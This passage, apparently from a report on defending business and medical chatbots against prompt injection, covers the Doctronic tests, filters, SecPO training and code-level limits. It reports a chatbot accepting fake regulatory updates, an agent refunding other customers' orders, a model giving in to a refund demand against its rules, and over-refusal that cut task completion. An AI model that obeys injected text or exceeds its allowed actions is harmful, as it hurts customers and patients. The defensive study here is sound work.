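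They then opened the browser's built-in developer tools. The chatbot's web page was sending the system prompt back and forth with every question, so anyone could read it without tricking the model. Worse, anyone could retrieve the 1,000 most recent conversations without logging in. The records contained no names, but they included the full text of questions patients and carers had asked over several months. According to its published description, the service did not store chat histories.

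The developers took the chatbot offline after the researchers reported the flaw to them in April 2026. The flaw was a missing access check rather than prompt injection, much like the one in the Black Lantern case. A buyer who tested only the chatbot's answers would have concluded it was fairly secure.

### What Mindgard reported about Doctronic

Doctronic, a New York company, runs an online clinic and a public chatbot that answers medical questions. Early in 2026, Utah began a pilot in which the company's AI renews routine prescriptions. Mindgard, a London firm that sells security testing for AI, tested the public chatbot in January.

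According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the testers fed the chatbot fake regulatory updates, and it accepted that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, and classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) adds that they had first got it to disclose parts of its system prompt, including its knowledge cutoff date, and then dated the fake updates after that. The chatbot accepted these rule changes from an unverified source, and nothing checked them against a real regulator's announcements.

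Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 and 27 January, and that the company closed each ticket two days later. The researchers told Axios in March that the flaws were still there.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that Mindgard had shown only that a chatbot can produce unsafe text, which everyone in the field already knew. The text did not authorise a prescription or change the system for other users. He also said the Utah version works differently. It gets the patient's drug list from medical records and renews only what a doctor has already prescribed, from a fixed list of 190 medicines that excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews every prescription. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

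Pavelle's answer is convincing about prescriptions if the software works as he describes. If code takes the drug and dose from a record, it doesn't matter what a patient persuades the model to write. No outside tester has publicly confirmed that the Utah system works this way. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that human doctors were reviewing every renewal during the first phase and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

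His answer is less convincing for advice, because people rely on what the public chatbot writes to decide what to do about their health. Still, Mindgard's testers misled the chatbot only in their own session, so a patient who asked about OxyContin would have got the normal answer.

### Whether the patient harms only himself

Companies often make this defence. Mindgard also tested Heidi, an AI tool that writes clinical notes for 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments, and got it to break its rules. Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, told the Otago Daily Times (*AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*) that "nothing" could happen to users, because a user would have to manipulate the tool deliberately in their own session and then choose to act on the result.

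An adult who spends an hour getting a clinic's chatbot to approve a dangerous dose for himself usually knows that he has made the answer unreliable, and he could have found the same bad advice elsewhere. The clinic has not misled him, though it may still face bad publicity.

The argument is harder to make for prescriptions, because other people can take the drugs. A patient who talks a system into supplying opioids can sell them. Pavelle told MedCity News that he doubted there was a large black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs, and he is probably right. The argument holds in Utah because the list leaves out the drugs people most want to misuse. It would not hold for a service that chose which drug to supply based on the conversation.

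The argument is also weaker when the chatbot writes a note for a doctor. Axios reports that a malicious user could influence Doctronic's medical summaries. Such a user could get a doctor to prescribe based on false information, like the patient at the pain clinic who misreported his dose on a form. Companies usually answer that the doctor will notice the error.

Clinicians don't always notice bad advice from an AI system, even without an attack. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a system that advised clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators found 115 potentially harmful recommendations. The clinicians seem to have followed 25 of them fully and 42 partly, and ignored the other 48. *From model failure to system harm*, which places the clinics in Kenya, also describes a later trial with 9,691 patients, which found no significant difference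 in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious injury that anyone attributed to the AI. Most of the bad advice that clinicians followed may therefore not have hurt anyone.

A deliberate attack can be harder to spot, especially if it makes the model leave something out. Goh and colleagues note that researchers had shown by 2025 that instructions hidden in medical images could make models worse at detecting cancers. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and medical images to make a model omit a diagnosis from its answer. Two physicians who judged a sample of the answers flagged almost none of these omissions. They apparently judged the answers alone, and a doctor who read the original letter would have a better chance of noticing.

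The argument fails completely when one person asks on behalf of another. If a father presses a chatbot until it approves a higher dose for his daughter, she is the one who takes it. He may not think he is manipulating anything, and may just be tired and sure that he remembers what the doctor said. Carers were among the users of the chatbot that Madrid-García and Rujas examined, and Doctronic has bought a children's health service, according to MedCity News' *Doctronic Acquires Summer Health to Expand into Pediatric Primary Care*. In one of Buskila's tests, the small medical model invented a daily dose of warfarin for a six-month-old baby.

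### Privacy and device rules

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers most healthcare providers, health insurers, and the companies that handle patients' data for them. It therefore generally applies to a chatbot on a hospital's patient portal, but not to a general assistant that a patient consults at home. Doctronic describes itself as HIPAA compliant, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). HIPAA governs the handling of patient information, so compliance does not ensure that a chatbot gives good advice.

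The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. KSL reports that the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care or decisions, while the states regulate doctors. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. They would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission, which some experts think they need.

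Britain's data protection law applies to anyone who holds health information, including shops and app makers, and it requires a stronger justification for using that information than for using ordinary personal data. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides what counts as a medical device. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes the agency's August 2026 guidance relevant to AI note-taking tools. Software that only transcribes speech is not a device, but software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that assesses symptoms is more likely to be a device than one that books appointments, which gives sellers a reason to make modest claims about their products.

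Lee and colleagues say that the FDA's and Europe's medical device rules focus on bias and normal operation and don't require adversarial testing, so a medical chatbot could pass a regulator's review before anyone had tried to mislead it.

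## Defences and what they cost

If a regulator's review doesn't cover attacks, a clinic has to choose its own defences, as a shop does. Prompt injection causes harm only when four conditions hold: anyone can put text before the chatbot, the model can't reliably tell that text from instructions, the chatbot has access to something worth misusing, and nothing independent checks its output. A defence works by removing one of these conditions or making it hold less often. It usually also makes the chatbot less useful to honest users, who far outnumber attackers.

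### Limiting what reaches the model

A filter is meant to block hostile text before the model reads it. The simplest kind is a list of suspicious phrases. *LivePI* (2026), a test of AI agents against indirect injection, includes a defence that looks for requests to ignore earlier instructions, reveal hidden prompts or impersonate a higher authority. Checking a list takes a few milliseconds but misses any phrase that isn't on it, so many filters add a small model that scores how hostile a message looks. Attackers who adapt to published filters and similar add-ons have often beaten them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists six such defences for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which attacks succeeded 83% to 99% of the time.

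*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests three layers of defence on a simulated customer support chatbot with 500 product documents. The first screens the customer's message. The second scans the retrieved documents, labels each piece of text by its source and tells the model which sources take priority. The third checks the reply for leaked instructions, harmful content or a change of character. The test used 284 attacks and 224 ordinary questions, and the table shows results averaged across GPT-4o and two small open models.

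| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Honest questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Screening messages | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Scanning and labelling documents | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Checking replies | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Documents and replies | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

NeMo Guardrails, an existing open-source product, let through 35.1% of the same attacks. The three layers added about 61 milliseconds to each reply, a delay no customer would notice. Of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers, 12 used new phrasing and 8 were mild suggestions inside a document rather than commands.

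These figures probably overstate how well the framework works. The attacks were fixed in advance, and many were paraphrases of one another. The paper describes no step to prevent versions of the same attack from appearing in both the training and the test data. The last column is also hard to explain, since extra layers should block more honest questions, not fewer. Ahmed and colleagues credit the document layer with stopping attacks before they reach the reply check, but that doesn't explain the result for honest questions, which contain no attacks.

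A false alarm rate of 4.8% is high when nearly all customers are honest. The invented shop in the worked example had 20,000 chats a month, 100 of them from cheats. With these rates and one message per chat, the framework would stop about 89 cheats and interfere with about 955 honest customers, or nearly 11 for each cheat stopped.

Marking leaves the untrusted text in place and tells the model where it came from. *INFUSE* (2026), another test of indirect injection, includes a defence that puts labels around each tool result and adds a reminder not to follow instructions inside. Another defence has a second model rewrite the text as neutral facts. Rewriting may remove a command, but it also exposes the second model to the hostile text.

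Marking retrieved text can also make attacks more successful. Kaya and colleagues repeated their planted-review test with tags around the retrieved text. Under the strict system prompt, the attack's success rate against OpenAI's models fell from 24% to 2% when the review arrived as a separate "system" message. Against Google's models, it rose from 13% to 63% when the review arrived as an "assistant" message, and from 13% to 33% under the "tool" label, which is normally the safest. Each Google figure is based on 30 attempts, so chance may explain the smaller rise but is unlikely to explain the larger one. A shop would have to test tags on the model it uses.

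The surest defence is to keep strangers' text out of the chatbot's documents. UGCBuster, one of the plugin study's two prototype defences, helps site owners do this for reviews and comments, which usually sit in their own containers in a web page's code. It groups text by its position on the page and uses an LLM to identify the groups that look like customers' writing, based on signs such as usernames and timestamps. The owner can then exclude those containers. On 30 pages from ten real shops, UGCBuster found the right containers with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. The test used ordinary pages, so it doesn't show whether a review could be written to make the LLM misclassify text.

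A chatbot that can't read reviews can't tell a customer that the boots run small. To keep some of this information, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) suggests having a copy of the model with no tools read each review separately. This copy can only tick fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary code adds up the ticks. A hostile review can make the model tick every category, but its author could have achieved the same with a glowing review. The chatbot still misses any complaint that doesn't fit a category.

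### Making the model harder to misdirect

Stricter system prompts cost almost nothing, and they stopped nearly all ordinary attempts to extract instructions or get free programming help from the simulated water-bottle shop, but they did little to protect its notification tool. The other prototype from Kaya and colleagues therefore uses an LLM to rewrite the tool's instructions, adding general warnings and specific rules, such as which channel and topics to use. Attack success fell by 40% to 75%, which is a large reduction for a few sentences of text. However, some of the models had misused the tool every time, so even a 75% reduction would still let one in four attacks on them succeed.

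Retraining the model goes further. The method of Chen and colleagues, SecPO, starts from pairs of replies to a text with an injected instruction. The good reply does what the user asked, and the bad one obeys the injection. Training makes the good reply more likely and the bad one less likely, while keeping the model close to its original self so that it stays useful. It does this by minimising

L = −log σ( β log [π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | x)] − β log [π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | x)] )

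Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the same for the original model, σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original. In the older method, Meta-SecAlign, x is the attacked text. That ties the new model to the original's behaviour under attack, which the training is meant to change. SecPO makes x the same text without the injection, because a perfectly resistant model would respond to the attacked text as the original responds to the clean one.

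The method also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, another LLM acts as the attacker. It proposes eight injections and revises them over 30 rounds, while a judge scores how well they work. In one test on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, an attacker with up to 800 tries succeeded on 93.7% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign. Stronger training attacks lowered the success rate to 60.9%, and the new formula lowered it to 13.3%.

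The next table covers agents with tools. In the adaptive test, the attacker could revise an injection up to 800 times for each of 80 tasks. The fixed attacks are 1,838 indirect injection cases from the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, whose settings include customer service and medicine.

| Model | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Fixed attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite fixed attacks |
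|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 81.3% | 50.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 45.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | 7.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 20.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 2.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |

In a customer service task, the user asked for a refund on one damaged item, but an attacker had inserted demands for bulk refunds in several places. The SecPO model refunded only the damaged item, while the Meta-SecAlign model refunded ten orders belonging to other customers. In a medical task, the attacker inserted a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The SecPO model correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids, and the Meta-SecAlign model gave the wrong diagnosis the attacker wanted. The researchers chose these examples to show the difference between the models and give no separate rates for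 customer service and medicine. Across 481 cases where the injection closely resembled the user's task, as in the medical example, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

SecPO assumes that the user is honest, so it doesn't cover customers who attack the chatbot directly. It also assumes that the software correctly marks which text to distrust, but the plugins that label reviews as "system" don't do this. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful fixed attacks, the model also finished the task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

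The retrained model was about as good as the original at ordinary tasks. Retraining took seven hours on eight specialised chips, and a compressed version runs on a single high-end graphics card. A hospital group or a chatbot supplier could do this, but a small shop that rents its model from OpenAI can't retrain it.

Resistance can also make a model too cautious. Claude Opus 5 had the fewest successful attacks in the table and completed the fewest tasks. On a separate set of 60 tasks without attacks, it completed 70.0%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues found that excessive refusals were a large part of the reason.

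### What the model makers report

Model makers publish test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. TechRepublic reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool results, worked 3.77% of the time on Sol and slightly less often on its two sister models. OpenAI measured these rates per attempt in its own test environments.

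If each of the invented shop's 100 monthly cheats tried once, a 0.05% success rate would mean about one success every 20 months. But the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 36.0% of the tailored scam tests in the simulated shop with 33 tools. OpenAI's test measures whether a user can override the model's rules. Scammers mostly lie about the facts instead, so a shop that took 0.05% as its likely fraud rate could be badly wrong.

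Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on the setting, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 worked 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% only to 57.1%. A customer service chat doesn't closely resemble either setting. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5 had the best result then recorded on a Gray Swan prompt injection test, and that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

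The best figure for a Google model comes from an outside test, in which adaptive attacks succeeded 90% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro running with little reasoning. All three makers now have newer models. Chen and colleagues mention recent announcements that report substantial progress, including those for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, but don't think anyone has solved the problem.

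### Limiting what the chatbot holds and can do

A business can also limit what an attacker gains, on the assumption that some attacks will mislead the model. What the chatbot can access then matters more than how often attacks succeed.

Least privilege, which limits a chatbot to the access its job requires, should come first. An order tool needs only the logged-in customer's records. An assistant that compares a shop's own products doesn't need to fetch outside websites, the feature Rein Security says it exploited at an unnamed retailer. With these limits, the chatbot has to pass more people to staff, such as someone asking about a gift that a relative ordered. Least privilege also can't prevent misuse of the powers the chatbot keeps, such as a refund agent's ability to pay refunds.

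Identity checks limit whose data and money the chatbot can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest either asking for the customer's login details when the model tries to act, or locking each session to one customer's data. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should enforce both. These checks fail if a thief has the password or if the code has a bug, as in the Instagram takeovers. They also shut out customers who bought as guests.

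Code can also enforce the refund policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tests an agent for a shop that sends refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer demanded a refund to a different PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in, even though the rule was in its system prompt. The researchers then wrote the rule as a condition that software checks before the refund tool runs, and the agent refused and passed the case to a person. *LivePI* has a similar layer that applies fixed rules to every tool call.

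A rule in code can compare a request only with what the shop has on record. It can confirm that a customer paid £45 for a kettle, but not that the kettle leaks. For claims the rule can't check, the shop can cap refunds. A cap cut the loss in the worked example by almost two-thirds, but it delays an honest customer whose £300 order arrived broken, because a member of staff has to review the claim.

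The software can ask for confirmation through a second channel, such as the code sent to Daniel's phone in the clinic example, before making changes that could hand over an account or reveal a medical visit. That doesn't stop someone who lives with the patient and can pick up their phone.

Human approval is the most flexible check and the easiest to overload. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Suppose that 1,000 chats a month end in a proposed refund and each takes three minutes to check. The reviewer would spend 50 hours a month on dull work, nearly all of it approving legitimate requests. If only the 100 largest refunds need approval, the checks take five hours, and the reviewer has time to read the original complaint instead of trusting the model's summary.

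### A furniture shop, worked through

The design patterns paper also covers what useful work a chatbot can do if hostile text will sometimes mislead the model. Its guiding rule is that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. One of its ten cases is a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions about products and opening hours, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders.

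Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the chatbot's documents contain no reviews and that the software prevents it from touching other customers' orders. The main risk is then the customer's own message. An attacker might persuade a customer to paste in text that makes the chatbot look up her details and send them out through a link or an image address. A visitor might also get the chatbot to insult the company, then post a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore consider keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture the largest problem.

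The mildest design considered is a topic classifier, a separate program that checks whether each message is about furniture and rejects those that aren't. It wrongly refuses a few customers. It also classifies each message as a whole, so a visitor can get an unrelated request through by attaching it to a question about sofas.

A stricter design, the action selector, compares each message with a list of requests the shop has approved in advance. If one matches closely enough, the software carries it out and sends back the result. An attacker may still trigger the wrong item on the list, but every item should be safe to run. This design is much less flexible because it rejects any request the developers didn't foresee.

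The remaining design, context minimisation, keeps more of the conversation. If a customer asks what a sofa costs, the model turns the question into a database look-up. The software then deletes the customer's words from the context, and the model writes its answer using only the look-up and its result. In the paper's example, a car buyer asks for a quote and tries to inject a large discount. The software deletes that demand before the model writes the quote. This would probably have prevented the Chevrolet dealer's one-dollar offer. But if the customer also mentioned that the sofa has to fit a narrow alcove, the model will not account for this unless the look-up included width.

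The paper's overview lists the action selector and context minimisation as the patterns that apply to the furniture shop, but the paper doesn't choose between these designs. In general, it advises building agents for one job, being clear about which text they may trust, and combining patterns. A shop could reasonably use the action selector for returns and cancellations, where a mistake costs money, and context minimisation for questions about products.

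Two gaps remain. The assumption about reviews was false for 13 of the 100 shops that Kaya and colleagues checked, and none of the designs tests whether a customer is telling the truth. Someone who falsely reports a broken sofa is making an approved request in the approved way, so the shop still needs its refund rules and its cap.

### Whether a cure is possible

Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because a useful chatbot has to act on some of what strangers write. The model learned from examples alone to distinguish their words from the business's instructions, so more training can make mistakes rarer but can't prove that none remain. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so some attack will eventually work.

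In a National Cyber Security Centre article, David C accepts roughly this conclusion, as does OpenAI in a statement quoted by Fortune. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent from computer vision, where researchers have worked for more than a decade on images altered to fool these systems and have not solved the problem.

The risk that a chatbot will act on strangers' words is the easiest to avoid. An action selector nearly eliminates the harm by letting strangers do no more than choose from a fixed list of safe actions. But a chatbot limited to such a list loses much of what made LLMs attractive to businesses.

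SecPO and the newer commercial models most strongly challenge the claim about training. Chen and colleagues say their results weaken the common view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. That seems right, since a model may hold up in practice without a proof of security, and code that people believed safe has also failed. The paper gives the example of several sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain programs. But for the SecPO model, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of adaptive attacks runs from 3.6% to 17.2%, which is still well above zero.

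Persistent attackers are less of a threat when attempts cost money. Successful adaptive attacks on the SecPO model cost an average of $34.90 each, compared with $5.92 for Meta-SecAlign, excluding failed attempts. Few people would spend that to win a £50 refund. The cost is less of a deterrent if the same wording works again and somebody publishes it, as happened with the Instagram method.

The argument against a complete cure is probably sound for any chatbot that answers freely, but a business doesn't need one. Shops let staff handle refunds even though staff also fall for lies. Both OpenAI and David C recommend limiting the damage from attacks as well as trying to prevent them. If attacks rarely succeed and the loss from each is capped, a shop can estimate its expected loss and decide that it is less than the cost of the staff it would otherwise need.

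That reply is much weaker when the possible loss has no limit. A refund can't undo the harm to a patient whose former partner has learned about her appointment at a fertility clinic, and one poisoned document may mislead everyone who asks the same question. In such cases the business has to prevent the harm in code, deny the chatbot the power to cause it or, as David C suggests, reconsider using an LLM.

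### Three deployments compared

The table gives the minimum checks that seem defensible for three common chatbots. It assumes that the question-answering bot has no tools or customer data, and that the clinic's agent books appointments but gives no medical advice.

| | Shop's question-answering bot | Refund agent | Clinic booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result | False answer, embarrassing screenshot, large bill | Steady losses from false claims | Disclosure of a patient's visit, lost appointments |
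| Least set of checks | Conversation history kept on the server; replies shown as plain text; no secrets in the prompt or documents; reviews excluded; spending limit | All of these, plus: login tied to the customer's own orders; payment only to the original method; amount checked against the order and past refunds; monthly cap; staff approval above it | The bot's checks, plus: code sent to the phone on file; access only to free slots and the verified patient's bookings; booking limits; fixed confirmation sent to the address on file; staff for urgent claims |
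| What customers lose | Answers drawn from reviews | Quick large refunds, service for guests | Quick service after a change of number |
| What still gets through | Wrong answers, some rude poems | Small lies about faulty goods | People with access to the patient's phone |

The question-answering bot needs no injection filter. A filter would interrupt honest shoppers to protect a system that holds nothing secret, and an occasional embarrassing screenshot would do the shop little harm. The plain-text rule is still worth having, because Lenovo's chatbot became dangerous when its reply opened on a support agent's screen. The shop should also write a strict system prompt, since it takes little effort to write, though nothing in the table depends on it.

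The most valuable check on the refund agent is probably the rule that refunds can only return to the customer's own card, because a stranger who takes over the customer's session then gains little. The remaining risk is mostly customers cheating on their own orders, which shops already handle with caps and records. A more resistant model would help, but the shop should test it on false stories as well as hostile commands.

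The clinic can't treat its losses this way, so the identity check has to come first. The clinic also needs a staff member patients can reach when the check fails, or the people locked out will include those who most need an appointment. A small clinic that can't build or buy all of this has a cheaper option: its chatbot can answer questions about opening hours and reply to every booking request with a link to the clinic's existing booking page, where patients log in as before.
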